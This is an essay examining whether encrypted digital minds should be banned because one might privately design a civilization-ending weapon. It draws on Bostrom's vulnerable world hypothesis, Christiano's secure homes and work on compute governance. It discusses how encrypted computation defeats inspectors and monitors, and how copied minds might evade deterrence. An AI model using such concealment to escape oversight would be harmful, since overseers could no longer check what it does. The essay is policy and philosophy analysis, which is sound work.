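# Must encrypted digital minds be forbidden because one of them could design a civilization-ending weapon?

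## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the idea of an unreadable mind

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological progress will at some point make available a capability that would almost certainly devastate civilization, unless societies become far better at policing individuals and governing themselves collectively. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the claim and gave it its standard formulation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). An encrypted digital mind is a mind that runs as a computation whose running state neither the owner of the machine nor any overseer can read. Nobody has built one, but writers on cryptography and philosophy of mind have worked out in some detail what one would be and why somebody might want to be one.

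Together, the two ideas suggest an argument. If a single person working in private could design a weapon that ends civilization, and an encrypted mind is the most private place a person could work, then perhaps nobody should be allowed to run such a mind. Each premise comes from an existing author, but combining them is mostly a reconstruction. Bostrom's examples are human beings with batteries, laboratories and pathogens, and the cryptographic proposals for digital people have nothing to do with weapons.

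### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a very large urn. Each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He attributes this to luck, since humanity has never had a policy that would have kept a black ball in the urn. Nor could humanity put one back, because "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." He counts scientific ideas, procedures and ways of organizing people as technology, along with machines, so a black ball need not be a physical object.

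The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually acquire capabilities that make its own devastation "extremely likely", unless by then the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for a world order with three features, all of which the present world has.

1. Preventive policing is limited. States lack the real-time surveillance and interception that would make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to carry out an illegal act, even an act that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
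2. Global governance is limited. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, least of all where states see vital security interests at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom uses "anarchy" partly in the familiar sense of anarchy among states, but also to mean that states cannot fully control what individuals do within them. Even well-run countries fail to prevent every murder. Societies survive this because one murderer can do only limited damage, and the hypothesis concerns what happens when that is no longer true.

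Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for more than a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom deliberately sets this high threshold well below human extinction, because he wants to know when the consequences of staying in the default condition become bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. He thinks that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

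Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks the available evidence would make it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because a world that contains a black ball can survive by changing the default condition in time.

### Easy nukes and bio-doom

Bostrom introduces the most direct kind of black ball with an altered history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb that used it required several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would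 have spread the knowledge. The general advance of physics would also have brought the insight within reach of any inventive student. A government ban on nuclear research would have led groups of banned physicists to guess at the reason, and confiscating the world's glass would have been hopeless. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with abandoned cities and harsh surveillance, and his pessimistic version ends with civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

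He calls this case "easy nukes" and uses it to define a Type-1 vulnerability, in which some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make civilizational devastation extremely likely. In the story, hundreds of people each destroy a city and together devastate civilization. They don't need to coordinate, because in a large enough population some small fraction will have a motive, such as hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. The danger depends on the overlap between the people who are willing and the people who are able. The actual size of the willing fraction is a disputed empirical question, but the concept requires only that it is not zero.

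The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. Two further scenarios illustrate this. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort produces a biological agent that can kill billions when released at a single point. Bostrom judges that the nuclear case might not quite amount to a civilizational vulnerability, since the great majority of cities would probably escape, but that the biological case clearly does.

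Each team's effort is the same in both cases, so the verdicts differ only because of how many teams have to succeed. Fifteen per cent of a world population of about eight billion is 1.2 billion people. If each small bomb killed a hundred thousand, a high estimate for a device of a few kilotons, killing that many would take twelve thousand bombs. That would require sixty thousand people willing to spend a year on the project and able to finish it undetected. Economic collapse might come sooner, but it would still take a great many bombs. In the biological case five people are enough, so the police could stop nearly every team in the world and still fail to prevent the catastrophe. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years under such conditions, and he points out that both Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect, and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons.

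Bostrom's typology has three other types. In Type-2a, powerful actors gain both the ability to devastate civilization and an incentive to use it. In Type-2b, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk and devastates civilization by accident. An argument about encrypted minds draws chiefly on Type-1, particularly cases like bio-doom, where a handful of people could cause the devastation and the decisive work could be intellectual. Bostrom's general remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities is extremely far-reaching preventive policing, which requires the police to see what people are doing, and encryption is designed to keep outsiders from seeing that.

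### What it means to encrypt a mind

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, define a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. This could include AI systems and brain simulations, even, in principle, a simulation of a particular person's brain. They surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise in early 2025. The median respondent put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90 per cent, and the probability that somebody will have created one by 2050 at 50 per cent. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience, but expected digital minds built by machine learning to come first. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important, so the figures are poor evidence of opinion in the wider scientific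 community.

Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or sent over a network, but not data in use. As Tom's Hardware explains in *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*, computers normally decrypt data for processing, which leaves the data vulnerable to attack. A simulated brain's data are in use whenever it is awake, so encrypting the disk that stores it would not stop the owner of the hardware from reading its thoughts as it has them.

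Fully homomorphic encryption closes this gap. The US standards institute NIST, in *Fully-Homomorphic Encryption (FHE)*, describes it as a way to compute arbitrary functions over encrypted data without knowing the secret key. In a simplified version, someone wants a stranger to add 5 and 7 without learning either number. The owner of the numbers adds secret amounts, 100 and 200, and hands over 105 and 207. The stranger returns the sum, 312, and the owner subtracts 300 to get 12. Real schemes are far more elaborate and support multiplication as well as addition, which is enough to build any computation. A machine can run a whole program this way, but nobody can read the inputs, intermediate states or result without the key. The operator still knows that a computation is running, how large it is, and usually which program it is.

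The obstacle to running an encrypted mind is speed. Today's processors can take thousands or even tens of thousands of times longer to compute on encrypted data than on the same data unencrypted, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted by Slashdot in *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*. Intel demonstrated a specialized chip in early 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported that it performed the mathematical operations involved between 1,074 and 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor. Those results are little evidence of how fast it would run a workload as large as a brain. Still, engineers are working to reduce the slowdown, so we cannot assume it will stay prohibitive when deciding what to permit in the long run.

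### Why a digital person might want a locked door

In *Secure homes for digital people*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) explains why people who exist as software on somebody else's machine need protection, and he proposes a design for it. Anyone who obtains a digital person's code can run any number of copies in horrible conditions. They can also control everything the person sees and hears, or restore an earlier version of the person repeatedly until they get the response they want. Christiano argues that digital people should control their own surroundings and sensations, and that nobody should be able to copy or rewind them without permission.

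His answer to the first is a "home", a small virtual environment that the person writes to their own taste. It has private storage, and the person can use computers inside it as they please and decide whether and how messages from outside get through. They then apply indistinguishability obfuscation to themselves and the home together. This cryptographic technique turns a program into a form that still runs but whose inner workings outsiders cannot make out. A long-running mind is too big to obfuscate in one piece, so the technique is applied to a controller that holds a secret key. In each cycle, the controller checks that the stored state of the mind carries a valid signature, decrypts the state, advances it by one step, encrypts and signs the new state, and returns it to the machine along with any message for the outside world. The machine's operator stores the encrypted states and feeds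 them in, but can never open them or alter them usefully.

This does not prevent rewinding, because the operator can save an old encrypted state and feed it in again. Christiano imagines an attacker who runs the same snapshot on a billion different inputs until one makes the person let their guard down. To stop this, he adds a small piece of tamper-resistant hardware that signs each input with a number that only goes up, so the controller accepts each step only once. He also sketches a version that replaces the trusted device with a quantum computer, and thinks it has at least an 85 per cent chance of working.

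Christiano estimates that obfuscation slows computation by a factor of about ten billion, which rules out obfuscating a whole person. The practical route would be to run most of the mind under homomorphic encryption, or some lighter protection, and obfuscate only the controller. He would not be surprised if clever methods reduced the total slowdown to a factor of two, but he also finds factors of ten or ten thousand quite plausible. A secure home could also fail if somebody breaks the cryptography, its software has a flaw, or an attacker talks the person into giving up their own source code. He expects secure homes to become cheap enough for some digital people but never to reach most of them, who with luck will have other reasons to feel safe.

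Christiano has a kidnapper in mind, but the encryption works equally well against anyone without the key, including a police inspector with a warrant. A home that keeps out a torturer also keeps out anyone who wants to check that its occupant is not designing a pathogen on the computers inside. No one has described a secure home that opens only to well-meaning visitors without trusting somebody to decide who those visitors are, and much of the later dispute is about who would decide.

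### Whether there would be anybody inside

All of this matters morally only if an encrypted mind is still conscious. If encryption destroyed consciousness, a ban on encrypted minds would silence no one and would, if anything, protect digital people from a procedure that ends them.

Before the current debate, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a thought experiment in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, crediting it to his former student Andy Drucker. Someone homomorphically encrypts a simulation of your brain, runs it, and hides the only decryption key in another galaxy. To anyone nearby, the computer would appear to be shuffling random-looking strings. Aaronson asks whether it is producing your consciousness.

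In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, Jessica Taylor (2025), writing as jessicata, argues that an encrypted digital mind whose key no longer exists is "probably conscious, though ordinary philosophical uncertainty applies". She starts from the assumption that an ordinary computer running a suitable program, such as a brain emulation, can be conscious. She then imagines encrypting the program and leaving the key beside the machine. Nothing is practically hidden, and the encryption behaves like one more layer of software between the program and the hardware. Her example is a company that encrypts its emulated workers and decrypts only their finished work. That work might include papers about consciousness, and it would be odd to say that no experience was involved in producing them. Next, the key is moved away a centimetre at a time until it is a light-year off.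 If the mind stopped being conscious along the way, either one particular centimetre would have to make the difference, or its experience would have to fade slowly without affecting anything it did. Finally, the key is destroyed. An event a light-year away that the mind cannot observe should not be able to end its experience.

Her argument is useful partly because she lists what a critic has to deny at each step. Someone who holds that only living tissue can be conscious may reject the first step. Someone else may accept that computers can be conscious but deny that an encrypted one is, even with the key in plain view, a position she calls "picky quasi-functionalism". The later steps are harder to deny, since doing so makes consciousness depend on remote events that make no physical difference to the computer.

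Aaronson explores a view, which he does not claim to know is correct, that consciousness requires a system to amplify microscopic fluctuations irreversibly into lasting records, as a brain may do. If the view is correct, it would seem to count against all digital minds, encrypted or not, because ordinary computers are built so that microscopic noise does not matter. The paper *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) argues from a simplified form of homomorphic encryption that no algorithm can generate experiences indistinguishable from those of a particular human being, and that uploading a mind would therefore in general fail to carry over that person's consciousness. So the serious doubts are mostly about whether computers can host minds like ours at all. A reader who grants that they can has little reason to think that encryption makes the difference,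 and has to treat the occupant of an encrypted home as a person with interests in privacy and safety.

jessicata draws one more consequence, which matters to anyone hoping to inspect such a mind. If the encryption holds up against every computer that physics allows, which cryptographers generally believe possible and nobody has proved, then even an observer who knew the exact present state of every particle in the machine could not work out in any feasible time what the mind was thinking. More sensors and better access to the hardware would not help. An overseer who insisted on knowing would have to obtain the key or prevent the computation from running.

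Does the possibility that one encrypted digital mind could design a civilization-ending weapon justify forbidding them all? The argument for a ban might also justify other, unreasonable bans, and it might overestimate what a lone designer could do. Enforcing the ban could create an overseer more dangerous than anyone it would catch.

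## The case for forbidding computation that no one can inspect

Most of the argument for banning encrypted minds comes from Bostrom's account of what a civilization would need to survive a Type-1 vulnerability. A supporter could argue as follows. Steps 1 to 4 are Bostrom's, and steps 5 to 8 extend his reasoning to minds.

1. Technological development may at some point give a handful of people the means to kill billions.
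2. Among billions of people, a few would use those means, and no threat of punishment would stop them.
3. Only preventive policing that almost never fails can protect civilization from these few, because every milder remedy leaves some of them free to act.
4. The police can stop a plot only if they can see somebody preparing it, and they may need that power before the dangerous technology arrives.
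5. A digital mind could do the decisive preparation, the design of the weapon, in its own thoughts or on computers inside its virtual home.
6. If the mind runs in encrypted form and the authorities have no key, they cannot see any of this work, however closely they watch the machine and the people around it.
7. Preventing the devastation of civilization matters more than the privacy and safety that encryption gives to digital people.
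8. Every state should therefore forbid minds that the authorities cannot read.

A ban would still let digital people keep secrets from their neighbours, their employers and the owner of the hardware, provided that some overseer could look inside when necessary. But an encrypted program with no experiences might also be able to design a weapon, so a consistent supporter would have to forbid any unmonitorable computation capable of the design work, whether or not it was a mind. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn of a related danger in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative theses. Where scarce knowledge is what keeps biological weapons out of most people's hands, they write, unrestricted access to AI advice may pose unacceptable risks unless other security measures exist.

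### Why milder remedies would not be enough

Giving up technological development would rule out every black ball, but almost the whole world would have to stop inventing. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic and that the resulting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour abandoning particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, which could let a smaller plant enrich uranium with less energy. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would compensate for the danger. He also wants protective technologies to advance faster than dangerous ones, so that the defence against a weapon arrives before the weapon or soon after it. These measures give humanity more time, but they offer no lasting solution if the defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if destruction keeps the advantage even when technology has matured.

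Changing people's motives would help little against a weapon that one person could use to destroy civilization, because the number of willing people would have to fall to zero. Bostrom estimates that halving this group, the "apocalyptic residual," might cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive the next black ball would be, and therefore how many attackers it would take, so he treats each order of magnitude for the number of attackers as roughly equally likely.

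His estimate is easy to reproduce. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, or at least 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. The range from one attacker to 8,000 covers about 3.9 orders of magnitude. Halving the residual to 4,000 would protect civilization only from technologies that need between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers. That range covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so the risk would fall by roughly 8 per cent.

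Screening works better while few people are able to do harm. If only the staff of certain laboratories could use a new technique, vetting applicants carefully might make a difference for several years. A government might likewise vet digital people before allowing them to encrypt themselves. A supporter of the ban would answer that a mind may acquire new motives after it encrypts itself, when nobody can check it again.

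Governments could also try to keep dangerous knowledge secret, as American law already allows in some cases. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treats all information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified, whoever produced it, unless officials release it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep quiet, but it does not cover inventors who never apply for a patent. Bostrom regards censorship as a stopgap at best, since somebody else can make the same discovery independently. If an encrypted mind made the discovery, a censor could not even find out.

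Restricting materials and equipment can work when a weapon needs something rare, but not when the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass, metal and batteries in the easy-nukes story. Deterrence stops most people, but part of the apocalyptic residual would attack even if they knew that the police would catch them. Greater caution among scientists doesn't stop people who intend harm. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to withstand black balls requires both strong global governance and extremely effective preventive policing, with the policing needed to stop individuals and small groups.

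### The High-tech Panopticon

The police would have to notice anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction, and intervene in time. Whether they could depends on how long the preparation takes, how visible it is, and whether it looks different from things people should be free to do. Bostrom thinks a state making full use of today's surveillance technology could plausibly deal with a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities. He describes the "High-tech Panopticon" to illustrate a more intensive system.

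Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The name is deliberately Orwellian, as a reminder of the full range of ways a government might use the system. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other clues to what is going on in real time. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Anyone who persists in a forbidden activity after repeated warnings may be arrested.

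People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, including most indoor spaces and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom also sketches a version in which a hundred randomly chosen citizens view an anonymized clip, and the authorities get the full recording only if at least ten think it deserves a closer look.

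He calculates that if the cost fell to around 140 dollars a person a year, monitoring the entire world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people that comes to about 1.1 trillion dollars a year. He does not estimate what the system would cost now, but he thinks falling prices for cameras, storage and computing may soon make it affordable. At 140 dollars a person, he finds it plausible that the system would save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and reduce spending on courts and prisons.

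The system protects civilization only if it covers everyone. If one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single unguarded country would undo every other country's precautions. Bostrom therefore calls a state that refuses the necessary safeguards, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, a "delinquent member of the international community". Even if it were otherwise admirably governed, it would be like a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but far more dangerous to its neighbours. He thinks effective global governance would help where states were reluctant. He adds that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis goes, a dominant superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would in theory do as well.

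A supporter of the ban would want it to apply in every country. Digital people can travel as data, so if most countries banned encrypted minds but a few did not, those who wanted encryption would move to the few.

### Hours or days of warning

Bostrom argues that if we wait for a particular danger to appear before building intrusive surveillance, there may be no time left to build it. He imagines a leading biology laboratory publishing a paper, and a popular blogger explaining a week later how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. In an unfavourable case, the authorities would have hours or days to impose close control, but a reliable system would take many years to build, not counting the time needed to win political support.

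International agreement might take even longer. The superpowers feared nuclear annihilation throughout the Cold War, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom suggests that states could build the surveillance capability in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that its mere existence might make oppression more likely.

Encrypted minds make the problem of timing worse. Police who put cameras on people late still see what happens from then on, but they could never open a mind that had already encrypted itself, or learn what it had worked out. A supporter of the ban can therefore argue that governments must forbid such minds from the start, because later inspection could not correct the mistake of allowing them.

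Instead of banning encrypted minds, authorities that knew where each one was running could order operators to pause them all at the first alarm and revive them when the danger had passed. Nothing in the design from *Secure homes for digital people* prevents this, since whoever runs the machine can stop an encrypted mind at any time and keep its encrypted state. Pausing would be a serious imposition on the people concerned, but a much smaller one than a permanent ban. It works only if the alarm comes before the weapon's design leaves the machine. If the first sign of a plot is the pandemic itself, pausing the designer achieves nothing, so the case for a complete ban rests on plots that give no earlier sign.

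### No screen to watch

Encryption already hides a great deal from the police, and Bostrom concedes that its spread makes the prospects for surveillance less clear online than in the physical world. He still expects strong enough physical surveillance to extend to the digital world. In the High-tech Panopticon, the authorities would not need to break encryption, because the cameras people wear around their necks would show everything they type and everything on their screens. A person at each end has to be able to read an encrypted message, and the camera can record it there.

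This solution depends on people having bodies. The occupant of a secure home reads, writes and calculates inside the encrypted computation, with no outside screen or keyboard for a camera to record. Christiano expects that the home could use terabytes of memory and teraflops of computing power (trillions of arithmetic operations a second) before it added much to the cost of running the person. A weapon designer could therefore do substantial computing in private. He also wants occupants to be able to hold encrypted conversations, so several of them could work together without their words being readable outside.

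The police could still wait for a design to come out and watch whoever received it. A supporter of the ban would reply that if the weapon were easy enough to build, the police would have very little time between the message and the attack. If so, the authorities need some way to inspect the computation itself, and writers on digital minds have suggested a few.

Bostrom and Shulman propose using a digital mind as an inspector. It would have full access to a private computer, report only whether criminal activity was taking place, and then delete its memories of the visit. If its source code were public, everyone could check how it worked. Such an inspector could search a machine without leaking legitimate secrets, which no human police officer can guarantee. But it has to be able to read what it is inspecting, so it could not inspect an encrypted mind unless somebody supplied the key. Bostrom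 and Shulman note that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

An overseer without the key might try to add an inspector to the encrypted computation. A commenter raises this possibility in the discussion of *ethics and anthropics of homomorphically encrypted*, a post about sealed simulated civilizations. In current homomorphic encryption schemes, whoever runs the computation knows the program and holds a public key, so they could build a larger program that contained both the original one and an encrypted inspector. The inspector would see the mind's thoughts in readable form and could change what happened next. It could not report to the overseer, because its output would also be encrypted, but the overseer could instruct it in advance to stop any work on weapons.

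The trick works only because homomorphic encryption by itself hides data but does not stop the operator from tampering with them. The signature check in Christiano's controller would reject a state that an inspector had altered, so this kind of search would expose only digital people who relied on homomorphic encryption alone.

A commenter in the same discussion makes an argument that could persuade some minds to open up voluntarily. The commenter reasons that a civilization whose conduct others would accept has an incentive to prove it, either by allowing limited access or by publishing some cryptographic proof about what is happening inside. Once the most acceptable civilizations have done so, those that remain sealed look worse on average, so the next most acceptable have a reason to offer proof too. Eventually only the abhorrent ones stay sealed, and an outsider may assume the worst of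 any that do. The commenter is worried about hidden suffering, but a supporter of the ban could make the same argument about hidden weapons.

This reasoning assumes that proof is easy and that innocent minds have no other motive for secrecy. Another participant replies that a sealed civilization has probably sealed itself against an adversary. A digital person afraid of kidnappers has a similar reason to refuse inspection. A mind would probably also struggle to prove that it was not designing a weapon, because a cryptographic proof needs an exact statement. Vaccine research and pathogen research may involve many of the same thoughts, which makes such a statement hard to write.

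### Speed, copies and numbers

An emulated human who thought at human speed could hide better than the rest of us and would be no more capable. But Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that uploaded people might become very powerful, because they might think much faster than biological humans by running on faster hardware, and because it might be possible to copy them like any other file. If both are true, a single uploaded brain could become a vast population of extremely fast thinkers.

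Bostrom and Shulman assume that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. In the "moderately easy" scenarios, a team of five works for a year. On Bostrom and Shulman's assumption, a digital person who ran a hundred times faster than a human and made four copies could do the same five person-years of thinking in less than four days. Only the thinking would be faster, since chemical reactions would take as long as they do now. But copying would also remove the plotter's need to recruit strangers, any of whom might go to the police.

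Encryption reduces this advantage. Christiano guesses that homomorphic encryption might eventually slow a computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A mind that could otherwise run a thousand times faster than a human would then run at one to ten times human speed. Each encrypted copy would also need far more hardware than an unencrypted one. The argument from speed is strongest only if the total slowdown is near the low end of his guesses.

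If one mind in a million is a potential destroyer, a world of eight billion people has about 8,000 of them, and a world of a trillion digital minds would have a million. But the proportion might be different for digital minds, because copies are not independent samples of human nature. Bostrom and Shulman observe that an AI whose goals do not refer to itself can copy itself to produce a population with identical motives. One destroyer could copy itself a million times, and a million copies of a gentle person might include no destroyers. So we can infer little about the danger from the size of the digital population unless we also know who is making the copies.

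Bostrom and Shulman add that groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal would challenge legal systems that rely on the fear of personal punishment. Such a group could spread across several countries and survive action by any one of them. Deterrence would then be even weaker than Bostrom thinks it already is among humans. They also suggest that rights such as freedom of thought need adapting for AIs with superhuman capabilities in the areas those rights cover, and compare this with campaign finance laws that restrict the political speech of billionaires.

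### How far anyone has argued for a ban

Bostrom and Shulman come closest to the full conclusion. They hold that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. Their reasons only partly overlap with the argument about weapons. Their first reason is to protect digital minds from cruelty on private machines. They also mention the theft of valuable knowledge that a mind embodies, the enforcement of ordinary laws, and the close surveillance that misaligned or criminal AIs might require during parts of the transition to machine intelligence.

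Elsewhere in the same document, Bostrom and Shulman write that advanced AI would dramatically accelerate innovation, including innovations that make the means of global destruction widely available. They cite the vulnerable world paper here and conclude that institutions able to regulate dangerous AI innovations may have to exist early in the transition, or even before it. A reader who combines this with the proposition about private computers needs only one more inference to conclude that governments should forbid encrypted minds because one of them might design a civilization-ending weapon. Bostrom and Shulman do not make that inference in these propositions, all of which they put forward tentatively, so the argument is a reconstruction from their work.

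Bostrom is just as guarded about human beings. He calls his analysis a "pro tanto reason" for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he gives no verdict on the overall balance. The reason also supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. In *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, an article about his TED talk in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, he told the reporter that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". In the paper, he identifies what a general capacity to survive black balls would require.

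In practice, Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking key biological materials and equipment, monitoring scientists in laboratories, and requiring biotechnology suppliers to know their customers. He warns that these would cover only some scenarios and might protect us only for a time. Anyone who wants to ban encrypted minds therefore can't rely on Bostrom to show that the danger outweighs what digital people would lose, and has to make that case separately.

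### Monitoring the chips that run AI

The nearest practical proposals would regulate AI by regulating the hardware it needs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Training a leading system often takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data centre, which is difficult to hide. A government can deny people access to chips, measure computing power, and focus on the few companies that dominate the supply chain.

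The mechanisms they discuss include an international registry of AI chips, mandatory reports of how much computing power developers use for training, remote enforcement through the hardware, and a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run. They present these as illustrations and disagree widely about which would be desirable.

One of the mechanisms, "privacy-preserving workload monitoring", bears directly on encrypted minds. It would check the kind or scale of a computation while keeping its contents confidential. Kembery (2024) explains in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that a regulator could use it without learning what the customer wants the computing power for. The scale of a homomorphically encrypted computation stays visible, and Christiano doesn't mind revealing that his program is a brain simulation, as long as nobody can read the state of the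 brain.

Workload monitoring might therefore help a government find encrypted minds and enforce a complete ban on them, unless their owners disguised the computation as something else. It would not help a government that wanted to permit encrypted minds and catch only those designing weapons, because privacy-preserving monitoring could show that an encrypted mind was running but not what it was doing. This kind of compute governance would therefore not be a substitute for a ban.

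Sastry and colleagues also recommend limits that supporters of a ban could not easily accept. They would exempt small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from governance. They would control computing in advance only where the risk justifies it, and they want regulators to review periodically which technologies they control. They warn that getting this wrong could threaten personal privacy and concentrate power. Exempting small machines adds little risk if only enormous training runs are dangerous. But if an encrypted mind could run on a small machine, the exemption would cover the computer that a supporter of the ban wants to inspect.

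Kembery explains why such exemptions may become harder to defend even for ordinary AI. He cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability falls by a factor of about 1,000 within five years. A threshold that captures every dangerous system today would miss equally capable ones later. He suggests graduated rules for rented computing power, under which customers could use a certain amount anonymously but would have to identify themselves or state their purpose to use more.

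He concedes that this would fail in a "vulnerable world" where dangerous abilities needed very little computing power, because regulators would face the "colossal and impossible task" of regulating almost every device with the power of a smartphone. In that case he turns to controlling scientific information, which Bostrom considers a stopgap at best.

A ban on encrypted minds would face the same difficulty if such minds came to need little computing power. As long as each one needs a data centre, inspectors could search a limited number of large buildings. If one could run on a household computer, the authorities would have to be able to check every household computer, including the great majority that had never run a mind.

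## The objection that the argument would also forbid private thought

The case for banning encrypted minds rests on the fear that somebody will do the decisive work on a weapon where no inspector can look. People have always been able to do that in their heads. A critic can therefore object that if the argument justifies banning encrypted minds, it also justifies banning private thought, and that anyone who finds a ban on private thought absurd should doubt the argument.

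This objection is a reductio ad absurdum. It is a reconstruction that takes Bostrom's published premises, adds steps that extend them to digital minds, and applies the resulting argument to human brains, which his paper does not discuss.

### Replacing the encrypted mind with a brain

The first four steps of the argument, on weapons, motives and policing, are about people in general and could be true in a world without digital minds. To apply the argument to private thought, the critic has to change only the steps about design, concealment and the weighing of interests.

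In Bostrom's own story, the decisive step in the design happens in a person's head. Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction. In the altered history, where a bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery, he could have carried the complete design home without writing anything down.

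A real pathogen is much harder to design than this imaginary bomb, and few people could do it in their heads. But the argument about encrypted minds applies only to a weapon that is hard to make mainly because of the thinking involved. If such a weapon is possible, a person with a notebook can get further in designing it than a person without one, and five people talking in private can get further still.

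All four settings hide the work from the police:

| Where the designer works | What hides the work today | What the argument would require |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain | Nobody can read a plan from neural activity | Compulsory brain reading, once a device exists |
| A paper notebook | A drawer, a cipher, or the lack of any reason to look | Routine inspection of private writing |
| A closed room | Walls, and the law on searches | Sensors in every room |
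| A whispered conversation | Distance and discretion | Microphones within earshot of everyone |

The remaining premise is that preventing devastation matters more than privacy. The possible victims are the same whether the designer is human or digital. A digital person has, if anything, more to lose without privacy, because a thief who obtains their readable state can run them again and torture them, while a thief who copies a human's notebook learns what its author wrote. Anyone who thinks the danger outweighs a digital person's privacy has to explain why it does not outweigh a human being's.

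States cannot forbid people from having brains, so the nearest human equivalent of the ban is a duty to submit to brain reading. Supporters of the ban must accept that duty, give up a premise of their argument, or identify a relevant difference between brains and encrypted minds.

### Accepting the result

A supporter of the argument can accept most of the table. In the High-tech Panopticon, the cameras and microphones that everybody wears would already cover notebooks, rooms and whispers. Someone who thinks survival may require that system will not be surprised that the argument leads there, and someone who finds it intolerable had reason to reject the argument before encrypted minds came up. The reductio therefore raises a new problem for the supporter only in the case of the brain, because Bostrom's system includes no brain scanner.

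The public might accept even scans of private thought if it were frightened enough. Bostrom mentions a policy of locking people up whenever unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1 per cent chance that they will try to destroy a city. In the easy-nukes story, he expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Voters who supported that would hardly object to a scan. But he adds that without such unmistakable evidence beforehand, the will to act may never appear. A plot worked out inside an encrypted mind might give no warning, so it would not win public consent for scans the way ruined cities would.

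A supporter who accepts this result must also ask for equally close surveillance of everyone who might design a weapon, not just a ban on encrypted minds. At present, humans may work in private and write in cipher. A state that banned encrypted minds now and left its human citizens alone would burden one group for a danger that both groups pose. Bostrom does imagine selective surveillance in a footnote, where only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags. But a government would need grounds for thinking digital people more dangerous than humans before putting all of them on such a list.

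### Speed, copies and a rule for everyone

The obvious grounds for treating digital people differently are that they may think faster, copy themselves and use far more memory. But a digital person need not have any of these abilities. One who runs at human speed and makes no copies can do in private about as much as a human being with a good computer, whether or not the digital person's mind is encrypted. If these abilities make hidden thinking dangerous, the law should refer to them.

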